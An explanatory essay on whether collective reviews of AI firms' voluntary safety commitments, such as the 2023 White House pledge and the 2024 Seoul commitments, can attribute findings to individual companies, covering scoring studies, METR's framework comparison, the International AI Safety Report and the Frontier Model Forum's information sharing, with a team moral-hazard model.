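# Whether collective reviews of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments can attribute results to individual firms

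## What have AI developers promised, and what is a collective review?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, these three and more than twenty other firms have signed voluntary commitments on safety, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. Firms that sign a joint set of these promises are called signatories. Academics, journalists and officials have since tried to find out whether the signatories kept their word, often by reviewing many of them at once. It is often unclear what a reader can learn about a single company from such a collective review, partly because of how reviewers report their results and partly because of the promises themselves.

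Two joint pledges, both older than the White House accord of September 2026, show this well.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had agreed to a common list of promises. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, counted it among the most explicit White House calls for managing frontier models. The list itself is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document with eight commitments. In brief, each firm undertook to:

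1. test its models for dangerous or harmful behaviour, with its own staff and with outside experts (a practice known as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system);
2. share information with other firms and with governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
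4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish reports on what its models can and cannot do and on their proper uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The firms stated that they intended to keep to the list until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

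Where the July text mentions particular models, the promises cover only models more powerful overall than any then released. It names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan for comparison, and DALL-E 2 for images. A signatory that never built a more powerful model would have few obligations under the first commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when more firms joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. Google, which signed in July, and Cohere, which signed in September, therefore apparently accepted different terms under what is commonly called the same pledge. A reviewer who holds both to one standard is making a choice that the text does not settle.

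### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second pledge came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. The official version is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), first published on 21 May. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a plain-text copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

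The central commitment in the Seoul text is that each signatory will publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks reach set thresholds. The firm has to state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that level, describe the measures that will keep its models below it, and say what happens if those measures fail. In the extreme case, the firm promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

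The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that follows the eight White House commitments almost item by item, including testing by outsiders. The French developer Mistral AI never signed the White House commitments, but it took on a version of most of them by signing the Seoul commitments.

Signatories must be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments don't specify who decides when the exception applies, so in practice the firm decides. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from this clause and the promise to assess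 risks before and during training. If a firm publishes nothing on some point, an outside reviewer can't tell whether it did nothing or did the work and told only its government.

### Who signed, and who checks

The firms joined the two pledges in five batches:

| Pledge | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
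| White House | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | Nine White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) and seven newcomers (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI) |
| Seoul | 7 February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

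The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the September signatories, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records Apple's signature. The UK government updated its Seoul list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four additions.

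That makes sixteen signatories for the White House pledge and twenty for Seoul. Ten firms signed both, so the two pledges together cover twenty-six companies. Their businesses differ. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Adobe sells creative software, and Anthropic develops frontier models, so an average across all of them doesn't describe any one kind of company.

Neither pledge created a body to check each firm. Wang and colleagues say a key design flaw of the White House commitments is that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them or to inform the public about progress. The Seoul signatories promised internal accountability and an explanation of how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but the text provides for no inspector, reporting form or penalty.

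Others have filled part of the gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025). It also kept a running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from about that time named seven signatories without a framework, among them Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, and noted separately that IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework. Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check, since the document is either on a company's website or not. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the firm follows it.

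### Collective reviews and the people who write them

A collective review is a single assessment, by anyone, of several signatories to the same or similar commitments. A firm's account of its own record does not count. For example, Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model, but it covers only Anthropic, and Anthropic wrote it.

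Reviewers differ in what information they can get. The industry could review itself, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, where several leading developers share safety practices. It could draw on internal records, but the reviewers would answer to the firms under review. A government can ask for material that the firms keep from the public, and the Seoul text gives it some basis for doing so. Governments can also collect the firms' own reports, as the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, began to do for the G7's code of conduct in February 2025.

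Independent evaluators mostly work from public documents. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into thirty indicators, which are narrow criteria that a reviewer can score yes or no. They applied these to all sixteen signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A campaign group usually works from the same public record but also has a cause to advance, so its choice of promises to score is worth examining.

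Journalists can question companies directly. For the first anniversary of the White House pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories how they had met each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. Such a review depends on how candid the replies are. Another anniversary piece, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, drew on the work of an independent researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, and called adherence "patchy". That description may well be right, but readers cannot use it to judge an individual firm such as Amazon.

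### Three things that attribution can mean

Attribution, in its simplest sense, means linking a reported result to a named firm. People who ask whether a review can do this for one company may be asking whose result it is, whether there is evidence about that firm, or whether the pledge caused the firm's conduct. The answers can differ, as the promise of outside testing before release illustrates.

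In the White House text, firms promise to use independent experts in testing "all major public releases of new models within scope". Ee and O'Brien point out that the text does not specify whether those experts get the version about to be released or an earlier one that may still change.

#### Whose result is it?

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. "Three of four" is a pooled result, meaning a total, average or general statement about a group of firms that doesn't give any individual firm's result. From this figure alone, a reader can infer only a three in four chance that any particular one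 of these developers had not yet provided access.

A reviewer could publish the same facts in two other forms, coded and named. In a coded result, the reviewer reports on each firm or model separately under a label that hides its name. For example, the reviewer might report that Developer A gave access while Developers B, C and D did not. Readers can then see how the firms differ, and perhaps B's reason for not giving access, without learning who B is. In a named result, the reviewer reports on each firm separately under its own name.

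A report can name the firms that took part without attributing results to any of them. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, members of the public spent several days attacking language models from eight developers. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the event for the White House as the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists all eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The two figures in its title are totals for the whole event, and the announcement does not report how each developer's model performed.

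Unanimous counts are an exception. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen White House signatories had joined some forum for sharing information, so anyone with the list of signatories can tell each firm's result.

#### Is there evidence about this firm?

A result for a named firm can still rest on very little evidence. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on outside testing. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point, and the other eight got a zero. By the reviewers' definition, a zero means that they found no public document sufficient to show that the firm had kept the promise, not that the firm had broken it.

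The zeros for outside testing cover different situations. Inflection said it had commissioned outside experts but gave no details. Microsoft reported that it was building capacity for outside testing, but the reviewers could not tell whether any outsider had tested its models. They noted no relevant evidence for Amazon. Amazon's zero looks debatable, because when the reviewers scored the company on publishing test results, they wrote that it reports using external red-teaming but leaves out the results.

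A signatory's silence has some significance because, under the White House text, the firms also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in public reports, at least for models within scope. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing may have kept its promise to test but not its promise to disclose. A reader who sees only a score of zero cannot distinguish that company from one that never tested.

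#### Did the pledge cause it?

A review may show, with good evidence, that a named firm had outsiders test its model, but the firm might have done so anyway, because customers wanted it or because outside testing was already its practice. Linking the testing to the pledge is causal attribution, which requires some idea of what the firm would have done without signing. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), a summary of Heikkilä's article, acknowledges progress on testing and watermarks but finds it "not clear what the commitments have changed".

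Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia a point for outside testing because it took part in the DEF CON event in August 2023. Nvidia did not sign the White House commitments until 12 September, so the point is not evidence that signing changed anything. The pledge may still have had some influence, since Nvidia may already have been considering it that summer.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between groups of signatories. The seven firms that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% across all thirty indicators, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues guess that the early signatories' business fitted the commitments better from the start. They don't think the extra time under the pledge explains the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months between signing and scoring.

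## How do collective reviews word and present their results?

The word or two before "companies" often determines whether a reader can trace a finding to one firm. Suppose a reviewer is reporting how many of the sixteen White House signatories let outsiders test their models. Here are four common ways to word the result, and what a reader could conclude from each about one signatory, Amazon.

| Wording | What follows for Amazon |
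|---|---|
| "All signatories did it" | Amazon did it, if the finding is true |
| "Nine of sixteen did it" | Nothing certain without a list of the nine; with the list, a yes or a no |
| "Most firms did it" | Nothing certain, and the number could be anything from nine upwards |
| "The industry has made progress" | Nothing, not even how many firms did it |

"All" is the strongest wording and the easiest to refute, since one counterexample is enough. The verb also affects what a reader can attribute to each firm. If a review reports that all signatories *say* they use outside testers, a reader can attribute the statement to a signatory such as Amazon, but not the testing.

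A count that doesn't name firms gives only the odds that a particular firm is among those counted, here nine in sixteen. "Most" is less precise, and "the industry has made progress" could be true if one firm improved a great deal while others got worse.

A finding can be hard to attribute even when the sentence reporting it names firms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers by name, reports in one summary sentence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Readers have to look further to find out which of the five firms' frameworks lack thresholds.

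### One verdict for seven companies

Melissa Heikkilä's anniversary article for *MIT Technology Review* describes the companies as they stood in July 2024, but it is still a good test case because it mixes several of these wordings. Heikkilä wanted to tell the public what a year of self-regulation had changed. She relied mainly on the six companies' replies. Two outside experts, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, also read the replies. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley warned in the article that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

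On the promise to test models before release, all six companies that replied said that both internal and external testers probe their models. A reader can trace that claim to each of the six. The details differ a lot from firm to firm:

- Anthropic and OpenAI said they test with outside experts before launching new models. Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute on Claude 3.5.
- Microsoft had worked with NewsGuard, an organisation concerned with journalistic standards, on deepfake risks in its text-to-image tool.
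- Google described internal testing of Gemini, and Meta described evaluations of Llama 3 in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks.
- Amazon appears by name only as one of three companies that worked with Thorn, a child-safety non-profit.

Heikkilä gave a verdict of "Good" to this commitment, not to any company, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a good mark for all seven signatories. One of them, Inflection, had declined to comment, and there was little specific evidence about Amazon. Wang and colleagues later gave Amazon and Microsoft zeros for outside testing, but they relied on published documents rather than replies to a journalist, so neither assessment is clearly wrong.

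Information sharing got a worse verdict, "More work is needed", but some of the findings under it are easier to trace to individual firms. Heikkilä reported that all seven signatories belonged to an AI safety consortium set up by a US standards agency. This includes even Inflection, since membership doesn't depend on whether a company answers questions. She also named the six signatories that had founded or joined the Frontier Model Forum. Other findings were less specific. For example, she wrote that "many" of the companies had contributed to guidance from the Partnership on AI, another non-profit, but didn't list them.

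Model security has the same problem. Heikkilä writes that "many of the companies" had introduced new cybersecurity measures in the past year and gives Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as an example. This tells readers almost nothing about Meta.

Her overall finding was that "the tech sector has made some welcome progress, with big caveats". This may have been a fair summary, but it is the part of the article that people are most likely to repeat and the least useful to someone asking about a particular firm.

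### What twelve safety frameworks have in common

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has the narrower purpose of describing current practice in managing severe risks. Its evidence is the text of twelve developers' safety frameworks, which METR quotes at length. METR has a stake in these frameworks, since it introduced the idea in 2023 and offers to advise developers on them, but readers can check its classifications against the quotations.

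METR looks for nine elements. They include capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards), conditions for halting development or deployment, and capability elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that brings out everything it can do. For each element METR gives a count and the names of the firms. It does not add up the results by firm, but a reader can turn the lists around:

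| Developer | Elements present, of nine | Elements METR does not list as present |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment; elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development; elicitation; timing of evaluations |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds; security of model weights; halting development; elicitation |
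| Nvidia | 5 | Thresholds; halting deployment; elicitation; timing of evaluations |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds; halting deployment; halting development; elicitation; timing of evaluations |

So METR's counts are fully attributable, but its summary is less precise. METR writes there that "the policies also establish conditions for halting development and deployment", without saying how many do. Most readers would take this to mean all twelve. By METR's own lists, nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, and Cohere's has neither. The summary also says that "all three policies" express an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, although the document covers twelve, and someone who read only the summary could not tell which three were meant. The same phrase appears in the March 2025 edition, which also covered twelve, so it is presumably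 left over from an earlier, shorter version.

In the table above, "present" can mean very different things, so the table is not a ranking. Eight developers get credit for conditions on halting development. Anthropic specifies that if a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs a stated security standard, the company will pause training until the standard is in place. The passage METR quotes from Nvidia is one sentence that mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without specifying who would decide or what would make a pause necessary.

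Google DeepMind's entries are also open to argument. METR supports both of the company's halting entries with the same passage, which gives examples of when the company would consider a model's risk acceptable for further development or deployment, and at most implies a pause. METR gives Magic no credit for halting deployment, although it quotes Magic elsewhere as promising to have "sufficient protective measures in place" before it publicly deploys models beyond the current frontier of coding performance. Another reviewer might have credited Magic with halting deployment and not Google DeepMind.

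### Why a list of shared features can miss the laggards

METR chose to look for what the frameworks share. That choice limits what its review can reveal about the weakest firms but doesn't make the review inaccurate.

Three of the nine elements (deployment safeguards, accountability and a process for updates) appear in all twelve frameworks, so they can't distinguish between firms. The other six distinguish firms only by whether some relevant text exists, so a developer can match the leaders on every element with much weaker promises. A practice that only one developer or none has adopted is unlikely to appear in a list of common elements, however important it is.

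Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same generation of frameworks for quality, with much less favourable results. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would get only a little over half of the available marks, about three times the median score. A table where half the developers have every element does not show this gap between the median and the best available practice.

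Frameworks also change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the AI Safety Index reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. These four are all the developers in METR's top group except G42 and Microsoft. A reader who relied on METR's December list in the autumn of 2026 would attribute to them a promise that they may no longer make in that form.

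### Twelve publishers among twenty signatories

The laggards most likely to escape notice are the firms with no framework to review. METR's twelve developers all signed the Seoul commitments (Google did so as a company, and its framework comes from its AI unit, Google DeepMind). That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR accounts for them on its separate, undated list:

- Six have not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
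- IBM has only its summary of existing practices.
- Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR mentions it separately and leaves it out of the twelve.

A more generous reviewer could count Samsung and report thirteen, or count both Samsung and IBM and report fourteen. An earlier version of the list had seven signatories without a framework, and the seventh was apparently Samsung, so METR changed its description of Samsung because of the company's document but left the total the same.

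The choice of denominator matters more. All twelve published frameworks contain some accountability measure, which is 100% of the firms that published one but 60% of the twenty Seoul signatories. Eight frameworks include conditions for halting development, which is 67% of publishers and 40% of signatories. Both ways of counting are correct, but the higher percentages cover only firms that had already kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish a framework.

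Besides publishing frameworks, the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, to halt. METR's elements don't match the Seoul text exactly, but they allow a rough check. Of the twenty signatories, twelve published a framework. Nine of these frameworks have capability thresholds, and six of those nine also have conditions for halting both development and deployment. By METR's reading, these six firms' documents contained the relevant wording at the end of 2025. METR did not set out to assess whether any of them would actually halt, so this figure is not a count of promises kept either.

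### How the International AI Safety Report counts frameworks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same twelve frameworks for a broader purpose. It synthesises scientific evidence for policymakers and includes a chapter on how developers manage risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than thirty countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise him. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Eight of the twelve companies that published the frameworks were among the report's industry reviewers, though this doesn't show that they softened the report.

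The February 2026 report states in its highlights that in 2025, 12 companies "published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". A preliminary update of November 2025 gave a running total instead. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, wrote that "at least 12 companies now have such frameworks" and that the number had more than doubled during the year. If the total more than doubled to reach twelve, at most five frameworks existed before 2025 and at least seven were new.

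The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web summary of the November document, states that twelve companies "have published their own frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025". This turns a running total into a total for one year, so a reader who looked up a company with an older framework would get the wrong date. The February wording, "published or updated", is broader but does not specify which of the two each company did. METR's undated list records an update for only four of the twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

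"More than doubled in 2025" could also suggest steady growth through the year. METR had already counted twelve firms with qualifying frameworks in March 2025, shortly after the Seoul commitments' deadline at the Paris summit, and it counted twelve again in December. By METR's definition, the growth came early, and no other signatory published a qualifying framework in the following nine months. The growth rate is accurate, but it makes the eight firms that still had no such framework look better than they should.

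Whether a review names the companies makes the biggest difference to what a reader can do with its findings. In November, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "three leading AI developers" had added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. A footnote identified the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The corresponding sentence in the February highlights refers to "multiple AI companies" without naming them. The evidence had not become weaker, but a reader of the later version has to work through the references to find out which companies it concerns.

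Sometimes the names behind a collective result appear elsewhere in the February report. Bengio and colleagues write that "a minority of frameworks" address further risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. That phrase alone doesn't identify the firms, but a reader can work out from the report's table of each developer's covered risks and risk levels that they are Cohere and Nvidia.

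In the same table, Bengio and colleagues record a risk tier or equivalent for all twelve developers, including Naver, Nvidia and Cohere, the three that METR leaves out of its count of capability thresholds. Nvidia, for instance, gives models risk scores from one to five, and higher scores require more senior approval. Whether Nvidia "has thresholds" therefore depends on which reviewer's definition the reader adopts, so even a result for a named firm has to be read together with the criterion behind it.

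No such table exists for compliance. Bengio and colleagues write that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks "so far remain limited", partly because there are no standardised external audits and little public information. They cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found "uneven fulfilment across measures" and infer that adherence probably varies between companies. In November they had written of the same finding that "AI companies" showed the most commitment to measures such as watermarking and the least to the security of model weights. The study appears to be the White House scoring, in which OpenAI got 83% and Apple 13%. If so, they left out existing results for individual firms. Much less evidence was available on compliance with the newer safety frameworks, and they list the degree to which companies meet their voluntary commitments as an evidence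 gap.

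## Who gets the credit for what the firms do together?

Better evidence of compliance would help most with promises that a firm can keep by itself, such as testing a model before release. Sharing information takes at least two firms, one to send it and another to use it. Suppose Anthropic and Microsoft each notice a different odd pattern of requests, and they have to compare the two patterns to discover that a single group is attacking both firms. If a reviewer credits each firm with whatever would have been lost without it, each gets full credit for the discovery, and the credits add up to 200%. The reviewer could just as defensibly give each firm half. A complete record of who sent what to whom wouldn't settle each firm's share, because two people could agree on every fact in it and still divide the credit differently.

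The White House signatories promised only to "work toward" sharing information, but each also promised to establish or join a forum where firms develop common standards and can exchange information on risks. A firm can join a forum on its own, and outsiders can check that it has. Once inside, the members act jointly, and outsiders rarely see what they do.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has disclosed

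The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

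- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
- threats, such as the people or methods behind attempts to break into a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of 16 February 2026, reports as its main finding that the member firms "have successfully shared the covered information". That would be true if all six had sent a steady stream of reports but also, on a natural reading, if one or two had sent nearly everything and the rest had mostly received it. The Forum mentions jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols among the things shared, but it doesn't say how many reports there were, when they were sent or what each firm contributed.

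In its issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum makes the stronger claim that the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum again gives no figures, and a reader can't tell whether "across" means all six firms.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* doesn't identify individual firms' contributions to information sharing either. Its single page on the subject gives the month of the agreement and the three categories. The only firm-level detail is in the March 2025 announcement. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried out briefings on Anthropic's publications about jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on threats, and had alerted researchers at other members. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published that material under their own names,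 so these examples don't show what any member shares in private.

The Forum does not break down the firms' joint contribution even when it is money, which is much easier to divide than information. The annual report describes the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot for outside research, and names the four firms that supported it (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) alongside several philanthropic donors. It gives the size of two rounds of grants, $4 million to 12 recipients and more than $5.2 million to 11, but not the amount each firm put in.

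The Frontier Model Forum is silent on information sharing because it wants to protect members' intellectual property and stay within competition law, and because some material is too dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak, for example, is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The Forum also argues that sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear it will expose them to regulators' penalties, lawsuits or a loss of ground to competitors. It warns that if taking part triggers a legal duty to report incidents, firms will sensibly share less.

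These are good reasons to keep a report's content secret, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of reports. They still have some force there, because a member that tells the others about thirty flaws in its own models might look less safe in a public table than one that kept quiet about fifty.

### How shared credit produced the scores

Wang and colleagues scored this commitment with four of their thirty indicators:

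| Indicator | Usual basis for the point | Firms that got the point |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | All 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | 9: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Scale AI |
| Forum shares information on risks | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI |
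| Shares information with government | An agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |

The US AI Safety Institute was a government testing body, and the Consortium was a large membership group attached to it. The reviewers gave Amazon three of the four points, citing its membership in the Consortium and the Forum and the fact that the Forum shares information. They cited no case in which Amazon itself shared information. Amazon may well have done so, but its score would be the same if it had only received information from others.

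The two points for sharing with government are easier to attribute, because each rests on an agreement between one firm and one agency and doesn't depend on what other firms do. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic gives the institute new models before and after their release.

For the other indicators, a lot depends on how far a reviewer lets membership count. Wang and colleagues took a middle course. They accepted the Consortium as a forum, but they didn't treat it as a place where firms share sensitive information on risks, or as a channel for giving the government non-public information, because they found no evidence of either. They did accept the Forum as evidence that its members share with each other. A stricter or more generous reviewer could have got very different scores from the same facts:

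| Rule for membership | Apple | Amazon | Anthropic | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium also counts as sharing on risks and with government | 75% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Rule that Wang and colleagues used | 25% | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| Membership counts only as joining a forum | 25% | 25% | 50% | 36% at most |

The bottom row excludes the eleven points that clearly rest on membership alone: two each for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and one for IBM. Amazon then scores the same as Apple, for which the reviewers found no evidence of sharing.

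Wang and colleagues' rule is a reasonable reading of the promise. The White House text requires a firm to join a forum that "can" facilitate sharing, so membership is fair evidence that the firm kept that part, but poor evidence of what it contributed. It is even weaker evidence of contribution because the reviewers' evidence ends three months before the Forum announced its agreement. For much of 2024, the Forum was still working out with its members' lawyers what they could share. Amazon and Meta joined only in May of that year and got the same credit for the Forum as its founders.

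Credit for other groups looks uneven. IBM got the point for sharing information with companies because it belongs to the AI Alliance, though the reviewers' note doesn't mention what the Alliance's members share. Inflection didn't get the point for its involvement in the Partnership on AI, and Adobe didn't get it for its work in C2PA, a coalition on labelling digital content, because the reviewers saw no sign that either group exchanges private information. IBM might have lost its point if the reviewers had also checked whether the AI Alliance exchanges private information.

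Wang and colleagues also excluded information that a firm had already made public. Meta claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits, but the reviewers counted this under public reporting. For the indicator on risks, they accepted only forums that restrict who may join and what members do with the information. This requirement is reasonable, since few firms would describe an unfixed flaw in an open meeting. But because only closed forums count, a reviewer can see little except the membership list. The reviewers acknowledge that a firm may not be free to disclose on its own what it has shared with others.

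### What shared credit does to effort

If every member gets the same credit, a firm has less reason to do its part. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1981, a working paper published as a journal article in 1982) analyses the general problem. "Moral hazard" here means the temptation to do less when nobody can see how much each member did. In the teams Holmstrom studied, a manager can observe what the team produced but not how hard each person tried. Readers of the Forum's progress update are in a similar position but have even less information, because they can't measure what the firms achieved together either.

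In a simple version with six firms, each unit of effort that a firm puts into sharing earns the group one unit of public credit, which the six split equally. Effort gets harder as a firm does more of it, so a firm that makes effort *e* bears a burden of *e*²/2. The burden is 0.5 for one unit of effort and 2 for two units.

For the group as a whole, more effort is worthwhile as long as the next small amount adds more credit than it costs. With this cost function, the cost of the next bit of effort is *e* per unit, and the credit it brings is always 1 per unit. The efficient effort is therefore 1 for each firm. But a firm choosing for itself gets only a sixth of the credit it creates. It maximises

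(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₆)/6 − *e*²/2,

where the last *e* is its own effort, and it stops when *e* = 1/6. This is its best choice whatever the other five do.

| What the firms do | Total credit | Share of credit minus cost, per firm |
|---|---|---|
| All six make an effort of 1 | 6 | 0.50 |
| All six make an effort of 1/6 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Five make an effort of 1 and one makes 1/6 | 5.17 | 0.36 for each of the five, 0.85 for the sixth |

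All six firms would be better off if everyone made the full effort, but each gains by doing less while the others work. The fraction of the efficient effort that each firm chooses depends on the cost function. If the cost were *e*³/3, the fraction would be about 0.41 instead of 0.17, still well short of the full effort.

Changing how the credit is split doesn't solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) goes through the proof that no rule can keep every member at the efficient level of effort if it depends only on the group's total and always hands out exactly that total. Members are tempted to slack off because, as *Multi-Agent Models of Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis) explains, each shares the benefit of its effort with the others but bears the whole burden. Suppose one of the six firms slacks off a little and the group loses a tenth of a unit of credit. To remove the temptation,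 that firm would have to lose about a tenth of a unit itself. Since nobody knows which firm it was, all six would have to lose that much, or six tenths in all, but the rule can take away only the one tenth that the group lost.

How well this fits AI developers depends on whether they divide credit. Unlike money, praise doesn't have to be divided. A reader could give every member full credit for what the Forum achieves, and each firm would then make the full effort. But these six firms compete for customers and staff, and praise they all receive doesn't set any of them apart, so the benefit to each is probably a good deal smaller. The rule that Wang and colleagues used for Forum membership gives even less incentive than an equal split. A member gets its points for belonging, however much it shares, so in this model a firm that cared only about the score would join and then do nothing.

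### When firms contribute anyway

There is no public evidence that any Forum member relies on the others to do the work. The model describes an incentive to do so, and real groups have several ways of dealing with it.

Members may be able to see what the others do even when the public can't. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and Rassenti (2015) tested the effect of peer monitoring in a virtual workplace. Free-riding was common when team members shared rewards. When they could monitor each other, weakly and anonymously and with no way to talk or make threats, teams did as well as people who were paid for their own work. The subjects were individuals, so this is only suggestive for large companies. But the Forum has just six members, and if a firm's researchers can see who sends useful reports, they will soon notice who never does.

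Timing can also discourage slacking. Georgiadis considers two people whose efforts are worth more in combination. The second sees what the first has done before deciding whether to work. If the first does nothing, the second won't work either, so the first has more to lose by slacking. A firm that expects the others to stop reporting when it stops is in much the same position as the first person.

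A group could also expel a member that doesn't contribute. In the six-firm example, a firm gains about 0.35 by not contributing for a single round. If the others then expelled it and carried on without it, it would lose at least 0.5 in every later round, so it should contribute if it expects the arrangement to last. The Frontier Model Forum requires members to have "clear intentions to contribute", but its annual report doesn't explain how it judges this or whether a member can be expelled.

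The threat of regulation can have a similar effect if it applies to every firm at once. Border gives a rule of this kind, under which each member receives a fixed reward if the total reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. In the example, each firm might get 0.9 if total credit reaches 6. A firm that cuts its effort then saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.9, so full effort by all six is stable. A government that promised to regulate the whole industry if voluntary sharing failed would apply much the same rule.

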